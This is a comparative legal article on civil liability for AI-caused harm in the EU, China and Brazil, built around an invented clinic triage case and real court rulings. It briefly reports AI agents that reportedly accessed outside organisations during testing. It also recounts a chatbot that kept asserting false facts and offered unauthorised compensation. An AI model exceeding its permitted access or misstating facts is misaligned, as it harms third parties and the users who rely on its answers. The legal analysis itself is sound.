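# Liability for harm caused by AI outside Europe and North America

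## How a claim for harm caused by AI works

Liability is legal responsibility for harm, which usually means paying money to the person who suffered it. When an artificial intelligence (AI) system contributes to an injury, a false accusation or a fraud, liability rules determine whether the company that built the system, the organisation that used it or an individual user must pay. If none of them is liable, the victim bears the loss. Most countries rely on general rules that predate AI systems, found in civil codes, consumer statutes and court precedents, though some have added provisions specific to AI. The old and new rules have much the same elements, which a single lawsuit can illustrate.

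In an invented example, a private clinic licenses a triage tool, software that asks arriving patients about their symptoms and ranks them by urgency. A foreign company, the developer, trained the underlying model. A second foreign company, the provider, adapted the model for medical use and sells the tool under its own name. The clinic is the deployer because it uses the tool in its own work. A 54-year-old woman comes in with nausea and an ache in her jaw. The tool ranks her as low urgency, and the nurse follows the ranking and sends her home. That night she has a heart attack that permanently weakens her heart, and she later sues.

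### What the patient must prove

In most legal systems, the claimant has to show that she suffered harm to an interest the law protects, that the defendant can be held liable for it, that there was fault or a defect, that the fault or defect caused the harm, and how large her loss was. She normally carries the burden of proof, so she loses on any point where the facts are still uncertain at the end of the trial.

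Her injury clearly involves a protected interest, since legal systems everywhere protect the body. Other victims of AI are in a weaker position. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. Defamation law protects reputation under its own conditions, and his claim never went ahead. Courts often protect purely financial interests even more narrowly, for instance when someone loses money by following bad automated investment advice.

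Finding a defendant is harder. The tool is not a legal person and owns nothing, so she has to sue a company or a person. The clinic is nearby, but its lawyers will argue that it bought a reputable product and could not inspect it. The provider can blame the underlying model, whose developer can reply that it released a general-purpose model and never sold anything medical. Tran describes a similar case, in which a Southeast Asian firm builds a medical chatbot on an openly available model from an American company such as Meta. Tran considers the local firm's liability relatively clear but the foreign developer's legally unsettled.

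She must next prove fault or a defect, and here the opacity of the technology begins to make her claim harder. A neural network computes its ranking from a vast number of numerical settings, and none of them is a readable rule such as "discount jaw pain in women". The companies she is suing hold whatever evidence exists, such as test results, version histories and the log of that evening's exchange. The tool may also have changed. If the provider sent out one update nine days before her visit and another the week after, the software her expert examines is not the version that ranked her, and nobody can test that version again unless somebody kept a copy.

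She must prove two causal links. The first is between the fault and the ranking, so she must show that the tool would have ranked her differently if the provider had tested it on more women. The second is between the ranking and the injury, and it fails if the nurse would have sent her home anyway or if treatment that evening would have come too late. Courts have long experience deciding whether prompt treatment would have prevented an injury. Suppose cardiologists testify that it would have prevented the lasting damage in 60 of 100 such patients. A court that asks whether causation is more likely than not, as courts in the English tradition do, finds causation and awards her full damages. If the figure is 40, that court awards her nothing, although some legal systems would pay her a share for the lost chance. There is usually no comparable figure for the link between the provider's testing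 and the tool's ranking.

Finally, her loss consists of hospital bills, missed wages and pain, and AI makes these no harder to measure. Loss matters more when a system slightly harms many people, because each would spend more on a lawyer than she could hope to win.

### Fault, presumed fault, strict liability and product liability

How much of this she really has to prove depends on the rule that governs her claim.

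Under *fault liability* a defendant pays only if it acted carelessly or intentionally, and the patient normally has to prove that it did. She can point to decisions that people at the clinic made. Perhaps management never checked how the tool performed on patients like its own, or gave the nurse ninety seconds per case and discouraged her from overriding the tool. The patient doesn't need to examine the inside of the model to prove any of this, so the deployer may well be easier to sue. But suppose the tool misses 2 heart attacks in every 100 and experienced nurses miss 4. A clinic that adopts the tool and supervises it sensibly has made its patients safer. It was probably careful, so the patient probably loses even though she was harmed.

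Under *presumed fault*, the test is the same, but the defendant pays unless it proves that it was not at fault. If the logs are missing or nobody can interpret them, the clinic loses. This helps the claimant when the tool is opaque, but not when the clinic has good records and a good tool.

Under *strict liability*, the defendant pays for harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. Legislators and courts have traditionally kept this rule for dangerous things such as explosives. The injured woman would still have to prove causation, but the clinic could no longer defeat her claim by pointing to the tool's excellent statistics. Critics object that the clinic then pays for the two patients whom the tool missed and gets no credit for the two whom it caught and a nurse would have missed. If nurses' own mistakes stay under a fault rule, the clinic may find it cheaper to drop the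 tool, and more patients will then go home with heart attacks. Supporters answer that the companies profit from the system and can spread the cost through prices and insurance, which an injured woman cannot do. Both arguments have merit, and which one weighs more depends on how good the tool is and on whether the law treats human and automated errors alike.

*Product liability* is a narrower kind of strict liability. A producer or seller pays, however careful it was, but only for harm that a defect in its product caused. The dispute is therefore about the tool's condition rather than the provider's conduct, and a low average error rate may not settle it. If the tool misses 2 heart attacks in 100 overall but 20 in 100 among women without chest pain, a court could well call it defective for those women. *Civil Tort Liability for AI-Induced Harm*, an article on what Vietnam might take from European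 law, observes that product liability works less well where a system functions as designed but an organisation uses it in the wrong setting or without adequate supervision. It argues that the law then needs a separate liability for the deployer, who chose the setting and was closest to the event. In many countries, a court would also first have to decide whether software is a "product" at all.

A defendant that pays the patient may then have a right of *recourse*, a claim to recover some or all of the money from another responsible party. For example, the clinic could pay her and then claim against the provider. The amount it recovers will depend heavily on the licence contract, in which a large software company may well have limited its liability.

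### The two European directives

Legislators elsewhere often compare their drafts with European Union law. The EU's revised product liability rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly count software as a product. If the clinic were in the EU, the patient would still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Once she had made her claim plausible, however, the court could order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, and would presume a defect if the provider failed to do so. If technical complexity still made proof excessively difficult after disclosure, she would need to show only that a defect or a causal link was likely, and the provider would have to rebut it. The provider could not avoid liability because the defect arrived in a later update, so long as it controlled the updates. Because the provider is foreign, she could sue its importer or its authorised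 representative in the EU instead. The directive does not make a clinic liable for merely using the tool, and it does not cover damage to reputation or purely financial loss. The provider would also keep one defence well suited to AI, which applies if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states may depart from this rule, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, notes that Finland will continue to exclude the defence.

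These rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026; the 1985 directive still governs older products. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved that date forward by one day. Member states must pass national laws to carry out a directive, and Reed Smith counted only three of 27 that had finished by late summer 2026. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), while Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. The second instrument, the AI Liability Directive, never became law. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to help victims who sue for fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under set conditions,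 presume causation. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it expected no agreement among governments. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return in October 2026, and the Commission defended the withdrawal. Some legal writing abroad, such as *Civil Tort Liability for AI-Induced Harm*, still treats the proposal as part of the current European system. The patient's claim against the clinic for careless use would fall under national fault law, without the proposal's help on evidence and causation.

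### Compensation, fines and criminal penalties

Suppose a health regulator now fines the provider two million dollars for selling medical software without approval. The patient receives none of the money, which normally goes to the state. An administrative fine punishes the breach of a public duty, often whether or not anyone was harmed. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the EU's AI Act, made the same point about that law, that fines can punish violations without compensating victims.

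To obtain a criminal penalty, a prosecutor has to prove an offence, generally to a higher standard than in a civil case. For serious offences, the prosecutor usually has to show that a person or company acted intentionally or with grave carelessness. The penalty may be prison. Some countries let the victim claim compensation as part of the criminal trial, but this is still a separate claim with its own requirements.

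The three can run at the same time and affect one another. The regulator's file may contain test results that the patient could not obtain. Under the European directive, the court presumes that the tool was defective if she shows that it failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent her kind of injury. But a heavy fine can leave less money to compensate her if the provider is short of funds and the state collects first.

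### Why liability matters for safety

Some months before the sale, the provider had to decide whether to spend another four weeks testing the tool on older women. If injured patients bear their own losses, the delay costs the company sales and saves it very little. If the company expects to pay compensation for missed heart attacks, the extra testing may cost less than the claims it would prevent. The deterrence argument for liability is that it makes those who control a risk bear its cost, even when no regulator has written a rule about that risk.

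The argument holds only if the party who pays can do something to prevent the harm. A judgment against the nurse would not get the model retrained. The provider can test and correct the model, and the clinic can decide how closely staff supervise it, so a rule that makes only one of them liable gives the other less reason to take care. Liability can also deter too much, as in the example of the clinic that goes back to its nurses.

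Product liability generally begins when a product reaches the market or goes into use, but some of the harm that worries European legislators happens earlier. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes the Commission's inquiries into incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly accessed outside organisations during testing. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A developer may therefore have a defence for harm caused during testing that it would not have after releasing the product. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, wants a liability act that also covers testing and development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

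### Where liability fails

Even a patient who wins her case may collect nothing if the provider is a start-up with few assets and no insurance. Compulsory insurance or a compensation fund can pay her instead, but someone has to set it up. The EU directive permits, but does not require, member states to use compensation schemes for victims of insolvent producers, preferably without public money.

Other victims never reach court. A patient may not know that software ranked her. Or suppose a hundred clinics use the tool, and its weakness with women adds 30 avoidable heart injuries a year to several thousand that would have happened anyway. Statisticians might detect the extra 30, but no individual woman can show that hers is one of them. Under ordinary rules of causation, the provider may therefore pay for none of them, which leaves it little reason to fix the fault.

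Some losses are too large for any firm to cover. Tran uses a scheme from the scholar Louis Pauly to sort risks by their complexity and by how long a response takes. Where victims are identifiable and losses countable, private insurers can set a price, and some are already piloting policies for chatbot errors. For nuclear accidents, private insurers cover only part of the loss, and states often have to back them. Tran places AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure among the risks that could demand a coordinated response from several countries. Liability has little effect at that scale, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. A developer with assets of 50 million dollars would lose the same amount whether its system did 50 million dollars of damage or 5 billion.

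## Liability for fault: China's national rule for AI cases

China has no statute on liability for AI, so the patient from the triage example would sue under the Civil Code. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, issued national guidance for judges on how to apply existing statutes to such cases. It announced the guidance, document Fa Fa 〔2026〕 No. 10 (the SPC Opinions), in *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026). The SPC Opinions have 24 articles. Two set out principles, nine deal with civil wrongs, five deal with intellectual property, and the rest cover procedure, crime and the courts' own organisation.

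In *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, Sarah Zhao, a partner at Rimon Law, describes the Opinions as a judicial policy document, neither legislation nor a formal judicial interpretation. They create no new law, though Zhao says they carry significant practical authority. A judge who orders a company to pay must still base the order on the Civil Code or another statute, and uses the Opinions to decide how that statute applies to a chatbot or a robot.

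The court's newspaper, People's Court Daily, described the drafting in *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026). A group that the court set up in 2025 collected the questions judges most often asked about AI, studied decided cases and foreign law, and consulted companies, academics and government departments. The court's adjudication committee, its highest internal decision-making body, then reviewed the draft line by line. The drafters left out questions on which they found no consensus, including two copyright disputes: whether copyright can protect AI output, and whether a developer infringes copyright by training a model on other people's works without permission.

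### Fault as the default

Under Article 3 of the Opinions, a defendant is liable only if it was at fault, unless a statute expressly provides for strict liability or presumed fault. This rule comes from Article 1165(1) of the Civil Code, which also applies to ordinary accidents. A judge therefore cannot impose strict liability solely because they think AI is unusually dangerous.

One exception is Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which requires a company whose handling of personal data harms someone to prove that it was not at fault. The patient would therefore not have to prove carelessness if the triage provider leaked her records, but she normally would if its software misjudged her symptoms.

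Under Article 3, the judge also weighs the setting in which the system operates, how autonomous it is, how transparent the technology and the information about it are, and how serious and widespread its risks could be. The judge then considers which precautions the developer and provider took, which were technically possible, and how far the user could foresee and control the harm. Article 2 adds that courts should distinguish general-purpose models from specialised ones, and open models from closed ones, when they divide responsibility.

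On these factors, the triage provider looks more exposed to liability than the company that trained the underlying model. The provider chose an emergency setting, where a mistake can kill, and it could have tested the tool on older women before selling it. The model's developer may never have known that anyone would use the model in a clinic. The clinic falls between them, since it could not retrain the tool but did decide how freely the nurse could overrule it.

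Transparency is harder to apply. A judge might hold that a company selling an opaque system should have tested it more thoroughly, or might conclude that the opacity made the error impossible to foresee. Article 3 does not rank or weight the factors. Fang Jianzhong, a professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, praises the Opinions in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* (2026) but lists the standard for finding fault among the points that remain hard to apply.

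The requirement to prove fault still applies when the stakes are high. Sun Haoliang, vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, writes in *规则转译* (2026), a commentary in the newspaper Legal Daily, that medical and financial uses of generative AI only raise the provider's duty of care. The patient would still have to prove a lapse to win, but it could be a smaller one than she would have to prove against the maker of a homework chatbot.

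Fault is also the general rule in Chinese medical law, with presumed fault and strict liability as supplements, according to Liu Ruishuang's *人工智能对医疗损害责任归责原则影响的探讨* (2025). Liu considers this workable while the AI only assists and a doctor's decision still determines what happens, but a poor fit once a highly autonomous system changes the chain of causation. The article proposes statutory compliance duties for those who operate such systems and a standard for what a "reasonable AI" would do. The triage tool is close to the boundary between assisting and acting autonomously. The nurse formally decided to send the woman home, but with ninety seconds per patient she may have used little judgment of her own.

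### Notice to the provider

Article 7 deals with generative AI services whose output violates someone's personality rights, the Chinese legal category that includes reputation and privacy. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a parent that a local schoolteacher went to prison for theft, and nobody prompted it to make this up. The teacher can notify the provider, and her notice must include her real identity and preliminary evidence of the infringement. If the provider does not promptly take necessary measures, such as stopping the infringing output, it is liable for the resulting harm.

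If a pupil with a grudge wrote prompts designed to produce the accusation, however, Article 7 makes the pupil liable for the harm, as a user who maliciously induced infringing output. The teacher can also sue the provider if it received her notice and failed to stop the output or block the prompts in time. For these cases, the Opinions refer to Article 1195 of the Civil Code, which makes an online service that ignores a notice share liability with the user for the additional harm.

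Article 1195, China's general safe harbour for online services, suits platforms that store what their users upload, because a victim can send the link and the platform can delete the post. A chatbot may store no copy of the false sentence, yet it can produce the same accusation in new words for the next person who asks. Sun explains that a valid notice therefore no longer needs a web address, and that the provider's duty extends to stopping generation and blocking prompts. The drafters thought the analogy justified because, as People's Court Daily reports, they saw generative AI infringement as essentially similar to older kinds of online infringement.

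The analogy is weakest for output that no user intended. A platform that hosts a libellous post can say that somebody else wrote it, whereas the chatbot's provider operates the system that composed the accusation. Article 7 still lets the provider wait for a complaint in the ordinary case. The teacher cannot complain until she learns of the accusation, and by then a school may have rejected her job application. For the patient with the heart attack, notice would come too late to prevent the harm, so her claim would depend on the general test in Article 3.

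However, a provider cannot always wait for a complaint before acting. The adjudication committee insisted that companies must not take the profits without the responsibility, and People's Court Daily reports that courts may apply Article 1197 of the Civil Code to providers that ignore obvious infringement. Under that article, an online service is jointly liable with a user if it knows or should know that the user is infringing someone's rights and does nothing, even if nobody has complained. Chinese lawyers call this the red-flag principle. It would apply to a provider whose logs contain thousands of requests for fake nude pictures of the same actress.

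The Opinions have no article on red flags. The drafters raised the point in a separate commentary on how to understand and apply the document, and the committee's position was only that courts would not rule out using Article 1197. That article is also worded for cases in which a user infringes, so it fits the pupil with a grudge better than a spontaneous hallucination. To cover a hallucination, courts would have to extend the article by analogy, as the drafters did with the notice rule.

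People who use AI to imitate others face more direct liability. Under Article 4, someone who generates a recognisable digital likeness of a person without consent and uses or publishes it violates that person's rights, as does someone who does the same with a synthetic voice trained on recordings of the person. Close relatives can sue over an unauthorised digital version of someone who has died. Article 5 covers the use of AI to piece together a person's private information from public traces. If delay would cause harm that is hard to repair, Article 8 lets a victim ask a court for an injunction against the user or the AI provider before judgment. Si Yanli, deputy head of the court's research office, gave the example of a person whose face appears in a fabricated sexual rumour, as the journalist Liu Yan reports in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026).

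### The chatbot that promised compensation

The first prominent test of the fault rule predates the Opinions. Zhejiang's legal newspaper, 浙江法治报 (2026), identifies the claimant only as Liang, who registered with a general-purpose chatbot in March 2025. On 29 June he asked it about applying to a university, and it gave him inaccurate information about one of the university's campuses. When he corrected and scolded it, it continued to state that the campus existed. It then generated an offer to pay him RMB 100,000, about 14,000 dollars, if its information proved wrong. After Liang pasted in admissions information from the university's website, the chatbot's reply acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

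Liang sued for RMB 9,999. Song Haiyan and Wang Mo of the law firm King & Wood Mallesons describe the judgment in *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), drawing on a summary the court released on 29 December 2025. Liang argued that the false information had misled him and that the promise was binding. The company replied that a model's output does not express the company's intentions, that it had taken proper care, and that Liang had suffered no actual loss.

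The court rejected the promise for three reasons. First, an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot make a commitment of its own. Second, the chatbot had not made one for the company, because it was neither the company's agent nor its messenger, and no evidence showed that the company had programmed it to offer compensation. Third, Liang could not reasonably rely on the statement, because such output is uncertain and probabilistic. The second reason leaves room for a different result where a company does configure a sales or complaints bot to make offers on its behalf.

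The court then chose fault liability over product liability. China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI classify applications of this kind as services. The court also reasoned that such a system lacks the standardised, stable and inspectable measures of quality expected of a product under the Product Quality Law, and that strict liability would burden providers excessively and hold back innovation. But if nobody can reliably measure a chatbot's quality, a claimant will also struggle to prove that its provider was careless.

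Applying the fault rule, the court examined three duties of care.

The strictest duty concerned content that the law forbids, such as toxic or illegal material, which a provider must review rigorously. For ordinary inaccuracy, the Interim Measures require effective steps to improve accuracy, but they do not require every answer to be right. The court thought the company was technically unable to check all output on every subject.

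The provider also had to tell users about the limits of its service, with conspicuous notices that the content was AI-generated and might be wrong, and clear warnings when someone asked a professional question that could affect personal safety or property. The court was satisfied with the notices the company had put on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface.

Finally, the company had to use the technical measures customary in the industry, so that its service was at least as reliable as the market average. Services for healthcare, psychological counselling or emotional companionship have to meet higher requirements, but this was an ordinary information service. The company had completed the security filings and assessments that the state requires, and it produced evidence of several layers of safeguards.

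The court found no fault and dismissed the whole claim. Neither side appealed, so the judgment took effect.

Liang had lost very little, so the case is a weak guide to serious injuries. Song and Wang point out that the court emphasised the absence of actual harm, and they leave open what care a provider would owe if a hallucination contributed to a death or to mental illness, particularly among children or other vulnerable users. The standard of average reliability is also weak, because a company that tests its medical answers poorly still meets it if every other company does the same. The court's higher requirements for healthcare would help the triage patient only if judges define them independently of what competitors do.

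### When providers have lost

People's Court Daily discusses the Hangzhou judgment alongside a case in which a court held a provider liable after its AI invented criminal charges. The newspaper does not name the court, describe the facts or report the award, so it is unclear whether the provider lost because it ignored a complaint or because it had taken too few precautions beforehand. The interests at stake help explain why the results could differ. A false criminal accusation damages reputation, which Chinese law protects in its own right, while Liang complained of a wrong answer that had caused him no loss. The person accused may also never have used the chatbot, and a warning on its welcome page does not protect that person's reputation.

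Two earlier rulings involved copyright in Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a company whose website generated images of the character to pay RMB 10,000. It found that the company had no proper complaints channel, gave users too little warning and did not clearly label the images. The Hangzhou Internet Court later awarded RMB 30,000 against a platform on which users shared small add-on models trained to draw Ultraman, because the platform should have known what its users were doing. An appeal court upheld that ruling. Both courts applied a fault standard and held the provider liable for inadequate precautions, which a claimant could observe without examining the model itself.

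The Opinions take a similar approach to copyright. A defendant cannot escape liability merely because AI generated the infringing content. Li Jian, who heads the SPC's intellectual property division, told reporters that responsibility should match a party's control and duty of care. Li said these depend on factors such as who supplied the training data, what each party contributed to the output and who profited (reported by Liu Yan). A user who knows of an earlier work and generates something substantially similar also infringes, unless an exception such as fair use applies.

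### AI products and the return of strict liability

However, strict liability applies when the AI is part of a product. According to Sun's summary, the relevant article covers AI products with a physical carrier, such as self-driving cars, which can directly injure people or damage property. To decide whether such a product was defective, the court considers its nature and purpose, its capacity to learn by itself and how much control the user had over it.

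This rule would probably cover a hospital robot that lifts a patient and drops her, but it would not cover a chatbot that tells her to stop taking her heart medicine, although that advice could injure her just as badly. For the triage tool, much may depend on the form in which it is supplied. If the clinic runs it as a program on an ordinary computer, the provider can argue that it is a generative service and that the patient must prove fault. If the same model comes inside a kiosk with a camera and a blood-pressure cuff, she has a much better argument that she was using an AI product. The European directive avoids this problem by counting software in any form as a product.

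She might also have a claim under Article 1223 of the Civil Code, which allows patients to claim against the producer or the hospital when a defective medical device injures them. Some software qualifies as a medical device for regulatory purposes, but the emphasis on a physical carrier gives a provider grounds to dispute whether a program alone can be defective in this sense.

*人工智能产品责任的立法更新*, a Chinese article on reforming product liability, argues that tangibility is the wrong test for a product and that even information produced by an AI system could qualify. It would separate products from services type by type. It would also introduce a presumption of causation and have courts consider updates and self-learning when a producer argues that the defect arose only after sale. Otherwise, that defence could be generous to AI producers. For example, a lifting robot might leave the factory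 in good order and learn an unsafe grip six months later, and its producer could argue that the robot had no defect when sold.

### Free open-source code

Many AI systems contain open-source code, which is published for anyone to use. The Opinions give its publishers some protection from liability, as An Ranran's report for the business outlet Yicai, *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (2026), explains in detail. When deciding whether open-source developers and providers are liable, a court generally considers the type of licence, its restrictions, their safety measures and how much they disclosed, and grants them an appropriate exemption. A more specific rule covers anyone who supplies some of the code modules needed to develop AI software, free of charge and as open source, and publicly explains their functions and safety risks. If another person's use of such a module leads to infringement, the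 court *may* find the supplier not liable.

In commentary that An quotes, the drafters justify this by arguing that someone who gives code away should have a lower duty of care, because they earn nothing from the licence and generally cannot control what others do with it. Shen Weixing, who heads an institute for AI and law at Tsinghua University, defended the exemption on similar grounds in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), a broadcast by the state television network, and added that open source helps AI to develop further.

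Bryan Choi disputes the general idea behind such exemptions in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026). Choi compares it to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that once shielded charities from lawsuits. A charity that serves free meals still has to keep the food safe, and Choi argues that donating code does not remove the ordinary reasons for requiring care either. The Chinese article on product liability also treats a separate open-source defence as unnecessary.

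The SPC's rule is narrower than a blanket immunity, since the supplier has to disclose risks and the court keeps its discretion. Its scope is uncertain, however. The rule refers to code modules, but many developers release a complete trained model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers as well as on code. It also appears in the part of the Opinions on intellectual property, so it is unclear how readily a judge would extend it to a physical injury. Fang lists the limits of the exemption for open and closed models as an unresolved question. For the triage patient, the answer could determine whether the company that trained the underlying model can be held liable, if it released the model for free.

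Disclosure still has some value for safety. A developer that wants the protection has a reason to publish the risks it knows about, and a company that reads about those risks and then builds on the code will find it harder to claim that it could not foresee the harm. But a developer that has honestly disclosed the risks may have little further reason to reduce them.

### The argument over fault

The SPC chose a fault standard mainly because of the state of the industry. According to Zhao, the court wanted to avoid excessive liability that could discourage innovation while the technology is at an early stage. It had signalled the same concern in its March 2026 annual report, in which it said courts had grasped the "margin for error" in technological innovation, as Yuanyue Dang reported in *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care* (2026). Shen recalls that the most controversial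 issue during drafting was the fear that rules of any kind might obstruct the industry. Shen thinks clear rules help companies to develop quickly, and that a fault standard assures them they will not pay when they have done nothing wrong.

The industry's youth is a stronger reason to protect start-ups than large companies. People's Court Daily puts the core AI industry at more than RMB 1.2 trillion (roughly 170 billion dollars) in 2025 and reports a forecast that related industries will exceed RMB 10 trillion by the end of the current five-year plan. Large companies in a sector that size could insure against many injuries or spread the cost across their customers. A start-up with one medical product may not be able to. The fault rule protects both, and a patient who cannot prove carelessness bears the loss.

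Sun supports the Opinions but acknowledges that providers hold the evidence victims need, and warns that victims' rights would become empty words if courts insisted on the traditional approach to proof. Li Jian made a similar point about copyright cases. The court responded by keeping the fault rule and strengthening judges' powers over evidence, including the power to draw conclusions against a party that withholds electronic data without good reason.

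That helps when a revealing document exists. If the triage provider has an internal test report on the tool's weakness with women and hides it, the judge can infer that the report is damaging. But perhaps nobody ran the test, in which case the woman can argue that the failure to test was itself careless. Or perhaps the engineers ran many tests and still cannot explain why the model ranked her as it did. Full disclosure then gives her thousands of pages but possibly no identifiable mistake. She may have nothing left to argue, and only a different liability rule would help her.

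*人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计*, an article on how a future AI law should assign liability, proposes such a rule. Strict liability would apply to high-risk AI, presumed fault to limited-risk AI and ordinary fault to low-risk AI. The developer would not be the first party liable for harm, and the choice between provider and user would depend on whether the AI is a product or a service. If legislators classed medical triage as high-risk, the patient would no longer have to show a mistake in the provider's testing. But clinics might also stop using a tool that outperforms their nurses, which is the usual objection to strict liability.

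The SPC could not have adopted this scheme by itself, because the Civil Code requires a statutory basis for presumed fault and strict liability, and a policy document is not a statute. The Opinions therefore show the limits of what the court thought existing law allowed. They do not settle which rule legislators should choose.

### The unfinished AI law

China has no general AI law in force, but several have been proposed. Legal academics published one proposal on 16 March 2024, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University translated as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024). It looks like a statute but has no official force, as its subtitle, "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars", indicates. Another group of experts had by then produced version 2.0 of a Model AI Law. According to the editors' introduction to Yang, Zhang and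 colleagues' *人工智能法* (2024), a set of essays on these proposals, most academics had come to favour legislation but still disagreed about its aims, structure and specific rules.

The government has since moved closer to drafting an AI law. When the Supreme People's Court (SPC) published the Opinions, it noted that the outline of the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for better AI laws and for work on rules that define the responsibilities of developers, operators and users. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), a June essay in a Hong Kong journal, describes China as committed to further research on AI legislation and to advancing the drafting. It warns against basing a law on a list of feared risks, because AI systems differ in their stage of development, abilities and uses. In September the SPC confirmed that China had not yet enacted a dedicated AI law, and Sun wrote the same on 30 September.

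Until legislators act, the court plans to fill the gaps through its national case database and its answers to judges' questions. Any statute that provides for presumed fault or strict liability overrides Article 3. A future AI law could therefore change who has to prove what in the triage case without an amendment to the Opinions.

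## Liability without fault: Brazil and other Latin American countries

Brazil has no general AI law in force either, but its Consumer Defence Code of 1990 makes suppliers strictly liable for both defective products and defective services. A victim's claim therefore does not depend on whether a chatbot comes inside a physical device. The Civil Code adds strict liability for activities that are risky by nature. Argentina's code has a broader version of that rule and Colombian courts have developed their own, while Chile mostly requires proof of fault.

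### The harmful chatbot answer

Article 12 of Brazil's Consumer Defence Code makes manufacturers, producers and importers liable, regardless of fault, for harm defective products cause to consumers. They are also liable for giving inadequate information about a product's use and risks. Article 14 applies the same rule to services. A service is defective when it is less safe than a consumer can expect, given how the company supplies it and the results and risks people reasonably associate with it. The supplier avoids liability if it proves there was no defect, or that the consumer or a third party was solely to blame.

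In Brazil, a woman whom a chatbot told to stop taking her heart medicine could sue under Article 14 of the Consumer Defense Code, even if the provider had tested its medical answers more thoroughly than any competitor. It would not matter if she had used the free version. The Superior Court of Justice (STJ), Brazil's highest court for ordinary federal law, held in a 2012 case against Google that a free online service can fall under the code because the company earns money from it indirectly. Article 17 also protects bystanders, so a schoolteacher whom a chatbot falsely calls a thief could argue that the code covers her even if she never used the service.

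The two sides would mostly argue about whether the answer was a defect. The provider would point to its notice that answers may be wrong, and say that nobody expects a general chatbot to be as reliable as a cardiologist. The woman could reply that people who read a general notice would still not expect a confident instruction to stop a particular drug. If the judge then asks whether the provider could have used a safer design, the inquiry becomes more like one about fault.

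Brazilian law differs most clearly from the EU directive when nobody could have known of the danger. In 2020 the STJ held a drug company liable to a patient with Parkinson's disease who had become a compulsive gambler, a side effect that the leaflet did not mention. The court rejected the defence that the risk was unknown when the drug went on sale, because it considered that the defect had existed since the drug's conception. The EU directive allows that defence unless a member state excludes it. An AI provider in Brazil would therefore struggle to escape liability by arguing that science could not yet predict how its model would behave.

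The woman who stopped her medicine would still have to prove causation. In *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso*, a study of Brazil's AI bill, the Rio de Janeiro law professor Mulholland (2026) discusses the lawsuit that parents filed against OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over their teenage son's suicide. Mulholland asks how far answers that a model generates by sampling from probabilities can count as the cause of a person's own act. The question is harder in Brazil because Article 403 of the Civil Code limits compensation to direct and immediate losses. Mulholland suggests that courts could presume causation where the harm is typical of the risk the defendant created. Heart failure soon after a patient stops her medicine would meet that test, but a fall on the way to the pharmacy would not.

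The triage patient's claim depends largely on whether a nurse or a doctor sent her home. The STJ treats nursing and equipment as part of a hospital's own service, for which the hospital is strictly liable. When the harm comes from a doctor's professional judgment, however, the hospital is liable only if the doctor was at fault. In the example, a nurse followed the software's ranking, so the patient has a good argument for strict liability. If a doctor had looked at the same ranking for ten seconds and agreed with it, she might have to prove negligence.

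### The biased credit decision

The code expressly covers credit services, and the STJ ruled on automated scoring in 2014, long before banks adopted today's AI systems. It held that lenders may score applicants statistically without their consent. It added that the scoring company, the database operator, the source of the data and the lender can all be strictly and jointly liable if they use excessive or sensitive information, such as ethnic origin, or if an applicant proves that she was wrongly refused credit because of incorrect or outdated data.

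This ruling would help someone whom a bank rejected over a debt she had already repaid. It is less suited to cases where the data are correct but the model has learned to use postcode as a proxy for ethnicity. Suppose a bank approves 70 of every 100 applicants from one district and 50 of every 100 from another, although the two groups have matching incomes and repayment records. A rejected applicant from the second district can prove the pattern, but she cannot easily prove that she is one of the 20 who would otherwise have received a loan. Mulholland describes such discrimination as a series of very small injuries that are grave in total but hard to attribute individually. Strict liability does little for this applicant because she would still have to prove causation.

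A collective claim suits her better. Brazilian law allows prosecutors and consumer associations to sue on behalf of a group. They could rely on the difference between districts without identifying the 20 people, but would need the bank's data to measure that difference. According to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026), a committee of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, approved a separate AI consumer bill in June 2026 that includes audits for algorithmic discrimination and a right to human review of automated decisions, though committee approval does not make it law.

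### When the victim is not a consumer

Some victims fall outside the Consumer Defence Code. One example is a job applicant rejected by an employer's recruitment software because it misreads her career break. She bought nothing from the employer or the software company, so she probably has to rely on the Civil Code. The Civil Code ordinarily requires fault, but under the sole paragraph of Article 927, a defendant is liable without fault if its normal activity by its nature involves a risk to the rights of others.

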